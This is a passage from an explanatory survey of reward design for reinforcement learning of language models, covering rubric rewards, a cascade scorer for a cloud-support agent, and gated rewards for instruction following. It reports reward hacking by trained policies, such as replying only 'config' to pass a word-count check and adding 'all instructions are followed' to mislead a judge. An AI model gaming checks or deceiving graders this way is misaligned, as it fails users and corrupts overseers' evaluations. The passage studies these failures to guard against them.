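- **Training.** They trained Gemma-4-31B with GRPO, using a reward for overall verdicts that matched its earlier separate ones. The share of conflicting verdicts in new conversations fell from 71 to 37.5 percent.
- **Rewriting the rules.** A program revised the rules to make them less ambiguous, adding exemptions and an order of priority. The two best versions resolved the conflict in 18 and 21 percent of new conversations and created one in 4 percent.

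The training is based on the assumption that the separate verdicts are the ones to keep. Liao and colleagues note that training in the other direction would be equally valid, and say developers should choose the direction explicitly.

OpenAI's grader checks each statement separately, so the other statements can't make it more lenient. The response types settle many conflicts in advance, for example by requiring an apology in a hard refusal but not in an answer to a harmless request. The statement "contains a short apology" is also less open to interpretation than an instruction like "Be warm". The Princeton findings therefore matter more for judges that apply a long, loosely worded policy all at once.

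Liao and colleagues did not train a policy on either kind of verdict. In the medical and science runs described earlier, which trained policies on both kinds, judging all the criteria in one call usually produced a worse policy.

### Written policies and rubrics as rewards

OpenAI has used rule-based rewards since it launched GPT-4, according to its *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*. For its later reasoning models o1 and o3, OpenAI used deliberative alignment, which teaches the policy itself to reason about the written safety rules before answering.

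With GPT-5, OpenAI also changed how it combines safety and helpfulness. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward that multiplies the two:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A clearly unsafe reply has a safety score of 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. With a sum, helpfulness could make up for a serious violation. A reply with a minor violation can still get a higher reward than a safe one. For example, a reply with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety of 0.5 gets 0.45, while a perfectly safe refusal with a helpfulness of 0.3 gets 0.3. Multiplying the scores also doesn't help when the judge wrongly gives an unsafe reply full marks for safety.

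In a controlled comparison with refusal training, human reviewers rated 90 percent of the new policy's replies safe, against 87 percent for the old one. They found the new policy's reply more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the old one's in 30 percent. The reviewers had not seen OpenAI's safety rules, so this is a more independent test than one based on the judge's own criteria. But the new training also used different example replies, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the product.

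Outside OpenAI, researchers have applied similar methods to other tasks. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses criteria written for each prompt instead of one policy for all of them. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge can return a probability for each criterion, much like OpenAI's grader. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025), Li, Gao and colleagues start with 100 safety rules and apply the five most relevant and revealing ones to each pair of replies. They then train a reward model on the results, a step that Mu and colleagues had removed.

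Weighted sums have drawn criticism too. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, point out that two answers can meet different criteria and still get the same total. They borrow a model from educational testing, which in its standard form is

chance of meeting a criterion = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (quality − b)))

Here b is the criterion's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. The method predicts a and b from the prompt and the criterion, then estimates the answer's quality from the judge's verdicts. On hard criteria in medicine and science, it gained 2.8 to 5.6 points over standard GRPO. In the standard model, if the judge checks every criterion, the estimate depends on the verdicts only through the sum of a over the criteria met. This is still a weighted sum, but the weights reflect how informative each criterion is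 about quality, not how important someone thinks it is. That could be a drawback for safety, because a rare but serious violation may need a large weight even if it indicates little about the rest of the answer.

The scale of each score also matters. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives the example of a text-similarity score that stays above 0.9 whether an answer has one mistake or ten. Such a score barely affects the ranking when it is added to others, so the paper's method spreads out each criterion's scores within the group of answers before summing them.

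Splitting a reward into criteria also doesn't ensure that the policy improves on all of them. In *Autorubric* (2026), a small training run used 402 prompts with about seven expert-written criteria each, and the judge cost about $12. The policy improved most on criteria for style, phrasing and format, but still didn't meet some of those about content and facts.

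## A cloud-support agent rewarded by exact checks, a cheap scorer and a judge

OpenAI's safety reward runs all its scorers on every reply and adds up their outputs. A *cascade* uses less compute by running a small scorer first and a more compute-intensive one only on some replies. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Adaptation for LLM-Based Technical Service Agent*, used a cascade to train a cloud-computing support agent at Alibaba and Fudan University.

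The policy, Qwen3-4B, reads a support ticket and takes the next step, either a tool call or a reply to the customer. The training set had 5,120 past requests, each with a *reference*, the step a human agent took. After supervised training, the team used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with 16 attempts per request, so one pass over the data produces 81,920 attempts to score.

### From exact checks to the judge

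A program first checks whether the policy took the same type of action as the human agent. If one replied and the other called a tool, the reward is zero. If both called a tool, the program checks whether the parameters match exactly. Language models score the attempt only if both replied.

The exact checks take almost no compute, and the policy can't pass them by writing fluent text instead of making a tool call. But they reject some reasonable steps. If the human agent looked up a log and the policy asks the customer to send it, the policy gets zero even if asking would have solved the problem.

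The cheap scorer is a *reranker*, a model normally used to sort search results by relevance. This one is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that compares the policy's reply with the reference and returns a score from 0 to 1 without reasoning first. The judge, Qwen3-32B, reasons before making the same comparison and takes about ten times as long. The judge's score is the probability of the verdict "consistent" plus half the probability of "partially consistent".

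Yu and colleagues preferred the reranker to embedding similarity, which takes less compute and compares the two texts as lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Two replies with opposite advice about rebooting a server had an embedding similarity of 0.74, while the reranker gave them 0.16. But the reranker underrated a casual paraphrase of correct instructions, giving it only 0.50.

The cascade then computes the reward as follows:

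| Reranker's score | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 0.05 × reranker + 0.95 × judge |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | reranker |
| Above 0.9 | 0.72 × reranker + 0.28 × judge |

When a reply has a low reranker score, as the paraphrase does, its reward depends almost entirely on the judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* uses a similar arrangement for mathematics, where a small language model reviews "appeals" of answers that a rule-based checker has rejected.

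The formula has abrupt jumps at its thresholds. A bad reply that the judge would score 0.10 gets a reward of 0.12 if its reranker score is 0.59, but 0.61 if its reranker score is 0.61, because the judge no longer scores it. The highest reward it can get is 0.90, at the upper threshold. A policy could raise its reward a lot through small changes in wording that move bad replies into the middle range.

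### Two scorers with opposite errors

In one ticket, a customer sees several "instance VIP (virtual IP address) migration" events in a database console and asks whether the instance will be moved. The customer hasn't said which instance, so the right step is to ask for its ID, as the human agent did. The table shows three replies, each from a policy trained with a different reward. The last column gives the average score from an ensemble of four larger models, which Yu and colleagues treat as the true score. The plain average is included for comparison and isn't part of their method.

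| Reply | Reranker | Judge | Cascade | Plain average | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident reassurance | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| Elaborate explanation | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Request for the ID | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

The reranker scores the confident reassurance highest, which is fluent and on topic. The judge scores the elaborate explanation highest and marks down the short question, which the cascade ranks first. If these replies formed one group, the question's advantage would be +1.08 under the cascade but only +0.10 under the judge alone, which would give the elaborate explanation +0.95.

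The plain average also ranks the question first, by about the same margin. The two biases favour different wrong replies, so they offset each other here, and any reasonable mixture would benefit. Unlike the average, the cascade reaches this order without calling the judge on the third reply.

Mixing the scores also does not protect against a reply that both scorers overrate. A reply with 0.94 from the reranker and 0.82 from the judge would get 0.91 from the cascade, more than the correct question. The two scorers' errors are also not always opposite. In another of the paper's examples, wording shared with the reference misleads the reranker, while the judge scores the reply correctly.

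### Which scorers were checked against people

Human experts labelled 152 examples to check the *consistency judge*, the ensemble's role when it compares a reply with a reference. Its verdicts matched 139 of the labels, or 91 percent (95 percent interval about 86 to 95 percent), with a kappa of 0.82. The paper does not say which of the four models, or what combination of them, gave these verdicts.

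The experts labeled 91 examples positive and 61 negative. A kappa that rounds to 0.82 requires at least four of the 13 errors to be wrong acceptances, the kind of error that matters most in training. If four were, the false-positive rate would be 7 percent, and if all 13 were, it would be 21 percent, so the rate could be anywhere in that range.

A second judge, the *utility judge*, decides whether a reply would resolve the customer's problem, even if its approach differs from the human agent's. It reads a summary of the whole ticket, which the policy doesn't have. It agreed with people 83 percent of the time.

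The evidence that the scorers producing the rewards agree with people is weaker, because Yu and colleagues compared the reranker, the 32-billion-parameter judge and the cascade with the ensemble. The smaller judge uses the same prompt as the consistency judge, but it may not match that judge's 91 percent accuracy.

### Fitting the thresholds and weights

The team fitted the cascade once, before reinforcement learning, on a held-out set of replies. They fixed the width of the middle range in advance, at 0.3 in the final setting, and searched for the thresholds and weights that gave the highest rank correlation between the cascade's rewards and the ensemble's scores.

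| Scorer | Rank correlation with the ensemble | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Reranker | 0.330 | 0.065 |
| Judge | 0.517 | 0.058 |
| Cascade | 0.517 | 0.030 |

The cascade ranks replies as well as the judge does, but no better. Its correlation is only 0.0006 higher, and that figure comes from the best setting in a sweep over how many replies skip the judge, so picking the best setting could explain the difference. Matching the judge is still useful because the cascade doesn't call it on about 32 percent of replies.

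These correlations pool replies to many tickets, so they may overstate how well each scorer ranks replies to the same ticket, which is the ranking DAPO uses.

The correlation of 0.517 also leaves the cascade's agreement with people uncertain. If we treat the kappa of 0.82 as a rough correlation between people and the ensemble, the formula from the DailyDialog case allows the correlation between people and the cascade to be anywhere from −0.07 to 0.91. If people and the cascade share nothing beyond what each shares with the ensemble, their correlation is about 0.42. That link is much firmer than the one in the DailyDialog study.

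The cascade clearly does best on calibration error, which is about half the judge's. However, DAPO standardizes rewards within each group, as GRPO does, and this cancels some of the errors that the measure includes. The average error can also be low even when some individual errors are large. In the ticket about migration events, the cascade gave 0.76 and 0.80 to replies that the ensemble scored at almost zero.

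### Several valid references

A support question often has several good answers, so a scorer that compares replies with a single reference will reject some good ones. Gupta and Joshi note that these false negatives lower Youden's J, and so weaken the training signal, just as false positives do.

Dialogue researchers faced this problem before language-model judges existed. Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, give the example of a caller who reports a break-in. The recorded reply asks when it happened, but asking whether anyone is hurt would be just as good. They paid crowd workers to write four more replies for each conversation in DailyDialog's test set and scored each system's reply against the closest of the five. For METEOR, a measure based on matching words, the rank correlation with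 people's ratings rose from 0.11 to 0.22. All eleven measures they tested improved.

Yu and colleagues got their extra references from language models instead. A small model wrote varied candidates, and a preliminary reinforcement-learning run supplied many more. A candidate became a reference if either the consistency judge or the utility judge accepted it. This raised the number of training references from 5,120 to 10,127.

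The intended effect shows in a ticket from a customer who wants to know which database tables have already been synchronized. The policy trained on single references asked for a workspace or similar detail in all four sampled replies, which averaged 0.11. The policy trained on several references asked three different questions and once explained where to look, and its replies averaged 0.29.

Extra references can also increase false positives, because a bad reply needs to match only one of them. If the judge wrongly accepts 5 percent of bad replies against each reference, independently, it accepts nearly 10 percent with two references and about 19 percent with four. Adding references is still worthwhile if the false-negative rate falls by more than the false-positive rate rises. For example, if the share of good replies accepted rises from 50 to 75 percent while the share of bad ones accepted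 rises from 5 to 10 percent, Youden's J, the difference between the two shares, rises from 0.45 to 0.65.

Some of the references were wrong. People checked all the additions to the test set and rejected 37 of 614 from the consistency judge (6 percent) and 76 of 474 from the utility judge (16 percent). At those rates, the additions to the training set, which were unchecked, would include about 500 bad references. More than half of the additions came from a policy that was already learning from a reward. If that policy had learned to produce bad responses that the judges accepted, those responses could have become references for the next policy to copy.

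After training with several references, the policy's score from the ensemble rose from 0.429 to 0.441 when a match with any valid reference counted, but fell from 0.357 to 0.347 when only the human agent's step counted. Yu and colleagues regard the fall as expected, because training no longer forced the policy towards one phrasing. But the new policy also did slightly worse (0.367 against 0.375) when the test added only references from the consistency judge. The gain therefore depends on references from the utility judge, which is the less reliable of the two, although people had removed its known mistakes from the test set.

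### Better replies or cheaper training?

The table compares the trained policies. *Adoption* is the share of replies that people accepted for use in a blinded study of 1,000 tickets.

| Reward | References | Ensemble's score | Adoption (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker alone | One | 0.389 | 44.8 |
| Judge alone | One | 0.413 | 44.5 |
| Cascade | One | 0.429 | 46.0 |
| Cascade | Several | 0.441 | 46.6 |

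Computing rewards took 129 GPU-hours with the cascade and 170 with the judge alone, a reduction of 24 percent. Judge calls fell further, by 32 percent, but the reranker still has to score every reply. The GPU-hour totals exclude policy updates, so the percentage saving over the whole training run is smaller.

The policy trained with the cascade also gets higher scores from the ensemble than the policy trained with the judge. The improvement is mostly in choosing when to ask for information. On requests where the human agent asked for information, the cascade-trained policy chose the same type of step 68 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for the policy trained with the judge and 53 percent for the one trained with the reranker. On requests that called for a solution, the three policies scored almost the same (0.462 to 0.468).

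The cascade trained a better policy than the judge did, which is odd because it was no better at ranking replies. The two scorers' biases may offset each other within groups, as in the migration ticket, and a correlation over all tickets would not capture this. Another possible explanation is that Yu and colleagues fitted the cascade to the same ensemble that later scored the policies. Two of the ensemble's four members are Qwen models, like the judge, the reranker and the policy, so they may also share blind spots.

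Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured how misleading such a setup can be. They repeatedly fine-tuned a small model on a stronger model's corrections to answers that a verifier had rejected. The task was school mathematics, where a program could check whether answers were correct. The error rate of the answers sent to users stayed near 3 percent as judged by the verifier, while the true rate ranged from 14 to 32 percent. Their verifier was a single model with no reference answer, so the gap is probably smaller for an ensemble that has references.

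A cheaper judge might save more than a cascade. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained policies on medical, legal and financial questions using judges at very different prices. Gemma 4 26B cost $0.45 per 1,000 medical tasks, compared with $133 for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the three models that scored the finished policies. On average, policies trained with Gemma scored within 1 point of the best policy in each test, on a 100-point scale. The researchers picked Gemma after seeing the results and didn't train a policy with Claude, so the study doesn't show that Gemma and Claude would work equally well as rewards.

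A judge's price and its agreement with the stronger models were both imperfect predictors of how well it worked as a reward. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with those models more than Grok 4.20 did, but an 8-billion-parameter policy scored 0.37 on medical questions after training with GPT-OSS-20B and 0.46 after training with Grok. Training with a very weak judge could leave a policy worse than before. An obvious comparison for the support agent would be training with a single judge of 4 to 32 billion parameters.

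The choice of reward also mattered less than the supervised training before it. Reinforcement learning with the cascade reached 0.348 without that training, below the 0.389 reached with the reranker alone after full supervised training.

### What adoption can and can't show

Adoption is the only result in the table that doesn't depend on the ensemble. Of the two policies trained with a single scorer, the ensemble scored the judge-trained one well above the reranker-trained one. Adoption was effectively tied, with people adopting the reranker-trained policy's replies on three more tickets out of 1,000.

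Yu and colleagues report statistical tests only for the policy trained with both the cascade and several references. The p-value, the chance of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference, was 0.042 against the judge alone and 0.030 against the reranker alone. A common correction for running two tests requires a p-value below 0.025. Neither result is that low, so the evidence for higher adoption is suggestive but weak.

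Those comparisons also change both the reward and the references. The comparison that isolates the cascade, 46.0 against 44.5 percent, shows a difference of 15 tickets, and the one that isolates the extra references shows a difference of six. The paper reports no statistical test for either difference.

The tests were presumably paired, comparing both policies' replies to each ticket. With two separate sets of 1,000 tickets, a gap of 2.1 points would have a p-value of about 0.35. Pairing helps by removing the differences between tickets. In the test against the judge, a p-value of 0.042 would mean that people's decisions on the two policies differed on roughly 100 tickets. At that rate, a study would need about 3,500 tickets for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 1.5 points.

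Adoption is also a noisy measure of quality. In *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026) found that operators at the company T-Tech accepted 51 percent of suggested text replies, compared with 87 percent of suggested clicks. Of all the rejections they analysed, 37 percent came from personal preference or concerned optional steps. In *Agent-in-the-Loop*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had reviewers compare Airbnb support agents' adoption labels with the replies the agents actually sent. The two were consistent in only 72 to 78 percent of cases.

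Random noise of this kind makes real differences between policies look smaller, just as a judge's errors make differences in pass rate look smaller. The small gaps in the Alibaba study therefore don't prove that the policies were nearly equal.

A more serious problem is that people may systematically accept replies for the wrong reason. In a simulated coding task in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), one assistant had a high acceptance rate, probably because its suggestions were short, but it did not produce more correct programs. A busy support agent might likewise accept a short, harmless reply that does little for the customer.

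T-Tech's live trial measured results more directly. It assigned about 15,000 customers to each group and recorded how long operators spent on each customer. Other operators graded the outcomes without knowing which system had handled them. Compared with human operators alone, partial automation cut operators' time per customer from 227 to 139 seconds, with no detectable change in correctness. A similar trial of the Alibaba policies could show whether those with higher adoption also solve more problems.

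### A fixed cascade and a changing policy

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds and weights stay fixed during training while the policy's replies change, so a reranker score of 0.8 may become less reliable.

Rajput and colleagues found that a fixed verifier misses a larger share of errors as the model it checks gets stronger. GPT-4o-mini accepted 12 percent of the wrong answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 55 percent of those from a 14-billion-parameter model, probably because the larger model's mistakes were subtler. The support agent stays the same size, so its errors should change less, but they could also become harder to catch as it improves.

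In the Alibaba results, about 32 percent of replies skipped the judge, and this share stayed stable across checkpoints. That is reassuring, because the share would probably have risen if the policy had learned to aim for the middle range, which the judge doesn't check. But a stable share doesn't show that the replies in that range stayed as good as before.

One alternative is to allow for changes in the mix of examples when fitting. RACER, a method from *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), learns when to use a judge that reasons and when to use a cheaper one that doesn't. It gives extra weight to examples where its choices lead to wrong or expensive verdicts, so that it still performs reasonably if such examples become more common. In the original experiments, reasoning helped judges most in mathematics and coding, and helped little or even did harm on safety and knowledge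 questions.

Yu and colleagues adapted RACER to choose between their reranker and judge. It called the judge on 75 percent of replies, used 135 GPU-hours and produced a policy that scored 0.421. Their own cascade called the judge on 68 percent of replies, used 129 GPU-hours and produced a policy that scored 0.441. RACER's protection against change therefore had no visible benefit here, though the final scores again come from the ensemble that the cascade was fitted to.

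A developer who doesn't recalibrate during training could send a random 2 percent of the middle-range replies to the judge anyway and leave the rewards unchanged. This would add less than 1 percent to the number of judge calls. If the judge's scores for these replies fell while the reranker's stayed steady, it would no longer be safe to leave the middle range unchecked.

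## Instruction following: program checks with a bonus from a judge

The exact checks for the cloud-support agent erred mainly by rejecting reasonable steps. Program checks can also accept bad answers, for example when the instruction is "use at least 200 words", and training then teaches the policy to write more such answers. To correct for this, developers have added a second scorer that reads the whole reply.

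### Passing the check without answering

Instruction-following prompts combine a request, such as a recipe for tiramisu, with one or more constraints on the reply. A short Python function can verify each constraint by counting words, searching for a required phrase or testing the format. IFEval, the best-known benchmark, has 25 types of constraint. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) added 58 harder ones in a new benchmark, IFBench, including one that requires the reply to contain two statements for every question. These functions don't test whether the reply answers the request.

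*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) shows how policies exploit this gap. One user asked what a piece of code does and required that the reply repeat no word more than five times. Before training on program checks, the policy gave a sound explanation that passed the check. Afterwards, it replied with only "config", which also passed. Another user asked for a list defining four musical terms, with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The trained policy put that mark before each term but defined none of them. In an example from Pyatkin and colleagues, a policy answered a mathematics problem by repeating the required keywords in bold.

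Yoon and colleagues measured the damage in five settings: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without reasoning, and Tulu 3 8B, an open chat model. They trained with GRPO on 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each, and the reward was the share of constraints the reply met. GPT-5.6 Sol then rated, from 1 to 10, how well replies to IFBench prompts answered the request. On average, the constraint score rose from 27.0 to 44.9 percent, while the quality rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

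Some loss of quality is unavoidable, since a recipe that never repeats a word will probably be worse than an ordinary one. Quality fell by 2.05 points on prompts where only the trained policy passed the check. But it also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where both the original and the trained policy passed. The constraint can't explain that loss, because the original policy's better replies also met it.

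Released models show the same pattern. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request scored 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and scored 2.00. In three pairs of published OLMo 3 models, the version trained with reinforcement learning met more constraints but gave worse answers than the version before it. That training also included other tasks, so the program checks may not explain the whole decline in quality.

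### A gate instead of a sum

The obvious remedy is to add a judge's score to the program's, as OpenAI's safety reward adds weighted terms. A *gated reward* instead counts the second score only when the first reaches some level. Pyatkin and colleagues introduced a gate for this task, with a reward model as the second scorer. Yoon and colleagues tested a simpler version with a judge:

reward = program's score + 0.1 × (1 if the program's score is above 0 and the judge's score is above a threshold, otherwise 0)

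Suppose a prompt has one constraint, the judge's scores run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.5.

| Reply | Program | Judge | Sum | Sum, judge's weight doubled | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer, breaks the instruction | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Poor answer, follows it | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Good answer, follows it | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.1 |

With equal weights, the plain sum ranks the poor answer above the one that breaks the instruction. Doubling the judge's weight reverses that order. With the gate, a reply that breaks the instruction gets 0 regardless of the judge's score.

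A sum with a small weight on the judge would also keep the order in this table, but it differs from the gate when every reply in a group breaks the instruction. If the judge gives four such replies 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, any positive weight gives the first an advantage of +1.5, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Training then reinforces a reply that broke the instruction. Under the gate, all four replies score 0, so the policy learns nothing from them.

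Other work also finds reward weights unreliable for setting priorities. *GDPO* (2026) reports that when one objective is much easier than the others, the policy often maximizes it regardless of the weights. Making the easier reward depend on the harder one worked better. In *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), changing the weights affected when a secondary reward came to dominate training, but not the eventual outcome.

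How scores are combined may matter less outside reinforcement learning. *RLearner-LLM* (Bao, Denny and colleagues, 2026) used two scorers to select pairs of better and worse explanations for training. Combining the scores with a sum or with a gated product produced policies that differed by about one percentage point on average in a test of logical support.

When a prompt has several constraints, a gate can still let writing quality outweigh meeting them. The original version by Pyatkin and colleagues adds 1 point if the reward model's score is high and deducts 0.5 if it is low, but only when the program's score is positive. If each constraint is worth 1 point, a well-written reply that meets one of two constraints gets 2.0, and a poor reply that meets both gets 1.5. In the version with a bonus of 0.1, the two replies get 0.6 and 1.0. With at most five constraints, each is worth at least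 0.2, so the bonus never outweighs one constraint. *CONCUR* (2026) addresses the general problem by adjusting the gated scores so that the priority holds between any two answers in a group.

### Lenient and strict gates

In Pyatkin and colleagues' experiment, the gate restored most of the lost quality but removed much of the gain in instruction following. The table below includes AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares general chat answers.

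| Training of Tulu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this stage | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Program checks alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Program checks and gated reward model | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

The gated policy kept only about a quarter of the improvement on IFBench. Some of the lost improvement may have come from replies like "config", which pass the program checks without answering the prompt, so the figures may overstate what a user would lose.

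Both of these gates still reward a poor reply that passes the check. Suppose four replies score 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 and 0 under the version with the small bonus. The good reply gets an advantage of +0.63, and the two poor replies that pass the check get +0.43 each, so training reinforces them about two-thirds as strongly. The bonus decides the whole ranking only when all four replies pass.

*IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) blocks this route by giving the judge a veto. The reward is 1 if the reply passes every program check, meets every judged criterion and fulfils the purpose of the request, and 0 otherwise. For example, if a prompt asks for a blog title inside double angle brackets, like <<title>>, a policy can pass the program check by copying "<<title>>" itself, but the judge should reject that reply because it contains no actual title.

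Guo and colleagues measured exploitation by giving the trained policies trap instructions that invite such shortcuts. A policy trained on program checks alone took the shortcut on up to 66 percent of them. They report that checking the purpose of the request reduced the rate from 14.5 to 7.6 percent. Without that check, exploitation remained high even with a KL penalty. The policy could still score 90 percent on IFEval, so a high score on that benchmark is weak evidence that the answers are good.

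A veto makes the judge's errors matter more. If the judge wrongly rejects a good reply, the reply loses its entire reward under the strict gate and only 0.1 under the lenient one. Wrong acceptances also matter more, because a reply that passes the program check needs only the judge's approval to earn the full reward. *AdvancedIF* (2025) used an all-or-nothing rubric reward and found that its policy began to add lines such as "all instructions are followed" to mislead the judge. Adding two criteria that had the judge check for such attempts stopped the problem in those experiments. Training the judge with reinforcement learning also raised its agreement with people from 0.656 to 0.728.

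By contrast, neither lenient gate used human labels to set its threshold. Pyatkin and colleagues chose a value near their reward model's average score, and Yoon and colleagues used each judge's average over the training examples. A threshold at the average separates better replies from worse ones, but the better ones may still not be good enough. With this threshold, a strict judge and a lenient judge would also award the bonus to a similar share of replies. A developer with a small calibration set could instead put the threshold where people start to call replies acceptable.

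### CALIF: a bonus without a judge

Yoon and colleagues also developed a method that needs no judge, called CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following). It starts from Bayes' rule, which gives

probability of a reply, given request and constraint ∝ probability that the reply meets the constraint × probability of the reply, given the request alone

The program check covers only the first factor. The original policy, which the training code already keeps for the KL penalty, can supply the second. CALIF gives this model the request without the constraint and computes the new reply's average log-probability per token. A bare "config" is an unlikely answer to a request for an explanation, so it should score low.

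Rewarding this likelihood directly created a new exploit in which the policy learned to repeat predictable phrases, since, unlike in the DailyDialog experiment, it writes the scored text itself. CALIF therefore sets two limits for each prompt, using two replies that the policy wrote before training. The lower limit is the likelihood of its reply to the request with the constraint, and the upper limit is the likelihood of its reply to the request without it.

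Suppose the limits are −1.6 and −0.9, and three replies pass the program check. A one-word reply at −6.0 keeps its program score of 1.0 but gets no bonus. A full explanation at −1.2 falls between the limits and gets 1.1. A reply that repeats one phrase exceeds the upper limit at −0.5 and gets 0. If the lower limit exceeds the upper one, no reply gets a bonus.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B on IFBench. Length is in tokens.

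| Training | Constraint score (%) | Quality | Average log-probability | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Program checks alone | 41.4 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Direct likelihood bonus | 36.8 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.0 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.7 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

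CALIF preserved quality but raised the constraint score only about a third as much as program checks alone. A stronger KL penalty gave a worse tradeoff between the two. When it was strong enough to keep quality at 3.98, the constraint score rose only to 23.0 percent. Across all five settings, CALIF raised the average constraint score from 27.0 to 34.6 percent and quality from 4.51 to 4.59. It also beat the original policies in 40 of 45 comparisons on three benchmarks with broader criteria, compared with 14 for program checks alone.

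### CALIF against two judges

For two of the policies, Yoon and colleagues compared CALIF with the gated judge reward, using either the original policy or the stronger Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge. In the table, the expert rubrics come from *AdvancedIF*, and FollowBench is a benchmark with constraints on content, style and format. Both columns give the percentage of replies that met every requirement.

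| Policy | Bonus from | IFBench constraint score (%) | Quality | Expert rubrics | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | Itself as judge | 28.1 | 4.64 | 30.2 | 60.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Stronger judge | 26.9 | 5.43 | 28.9 | 63.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B | CALIF | 29.8 | 5.23 | 32.9 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | Itself as judge | 39.3 | 5.23 | 44.2 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | Stronger judge | 41.0 | 5.32 | 46.9 | 66.1 |
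| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | CALIF | 43.3 | 4.95 | 46.2 | 70.4 |

CALIF beat both judges on 10 of 11 measures for Tulu and 7 of 11 for Qwen. On FollowBench, both judge-trained versions of Tulu scored below the original policy's 65.3.

The stronger judge produced the highest quality scores for both policies. This measure favours the judges, because GPT-5.6 Sol rated quality with the training judges' prompt. The stronger judge also did slightly better on the expert rubrics for Qwen, which the shared prompt doesn't explain, but the 0.7-point gap is smaller than the variation between repeated tests.

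The comparison doesn't show that likelihood beats judges in general, because CALIF can remove a reply's whole reward, whereas the judge can only withhold a bonus of 0.1. Pyatkin and colleagues' original gate also deducted reward for poor replies, which this judge doesn't do. Yoon and colleagues tried CALIF with bonuses from 0.001 to 1.0 but don't report testing a range of bonuses for the judges. The comparison would be fairer if the judge could also remove the whole reward.

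CALIF needs less compute than a judge, since it adds at most one pass through a model already in memory, while a judge must generate a score for every reply. But it relies on the original policy to answer requests well. That policy may assign a fluent false claim the same probability as a true one, so the method preserves the policy's existing behavior more than it improves its answers.

### Sending each task to a suitable scorer

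*Routing* assigns each task to one scorer according to its type. *VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) routes the individual constraints within a prompt. Code checks length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, judges constraints such as style. When the task was to choose which of two replies followed the instructions better, code alone was right 48.6 percent of the time, the judge alone 37.4 percent and the combination 58.1 percent. Code did badly when the replies differed in style or content (13.2 percent), and the judge did badly on countable constraints (31.5 percent). Scores this far below half probably mean that ties counted as errors.

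The training reward averages the verdicts from code and the judge. Training an earlier version of Tulu 3 with this reward raised its IFEval score from 68.4 to 84.5 and its AlpacaEval score from 7.9 to 22.0. The AlpacaEval score fell when training used program checks alone, but the policy trained with the combined reward started from a much lower score and had more room to improve.

Routing can also send different prompts to different scorers. In *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, Gulhane and Indurthi (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that reads images and text. Rules scored the questions with checkable answers, about three quarters of the data, and a reward model scored the open-ended ones. The average on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 39.3 to 42.3 with the reward model alone and to 44.4 with routing. Adding a reward for correct format raised it to 45.1.

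Gulhane and Indurthi present the last figure as the hybrid's result, so in their main comparison they credit routing with part of the gain from the format reward. They also report no run with rules alone and no test of open-ended conversation. The study therefore supports using rules for mathematics, but it doesn't show what the reward model contributed elsewhere.

*BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested all three options on the same 3-billion-parameter policy. Its hybrid gives a reward of 1 for an exact match with the reference answer and otherwise uses the reward model's score, mapped to the range from 0 to 1. This is a fallback rather than routing, because either scorer can set the reward for any prompt.

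| Reward | MathVista (mathematics) | LLaVA-Wild (conversation) | WildVision (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.8 | 82.3 | 48.4 |
| Rules alone | 63.1 | 80.3 | 46.4 |
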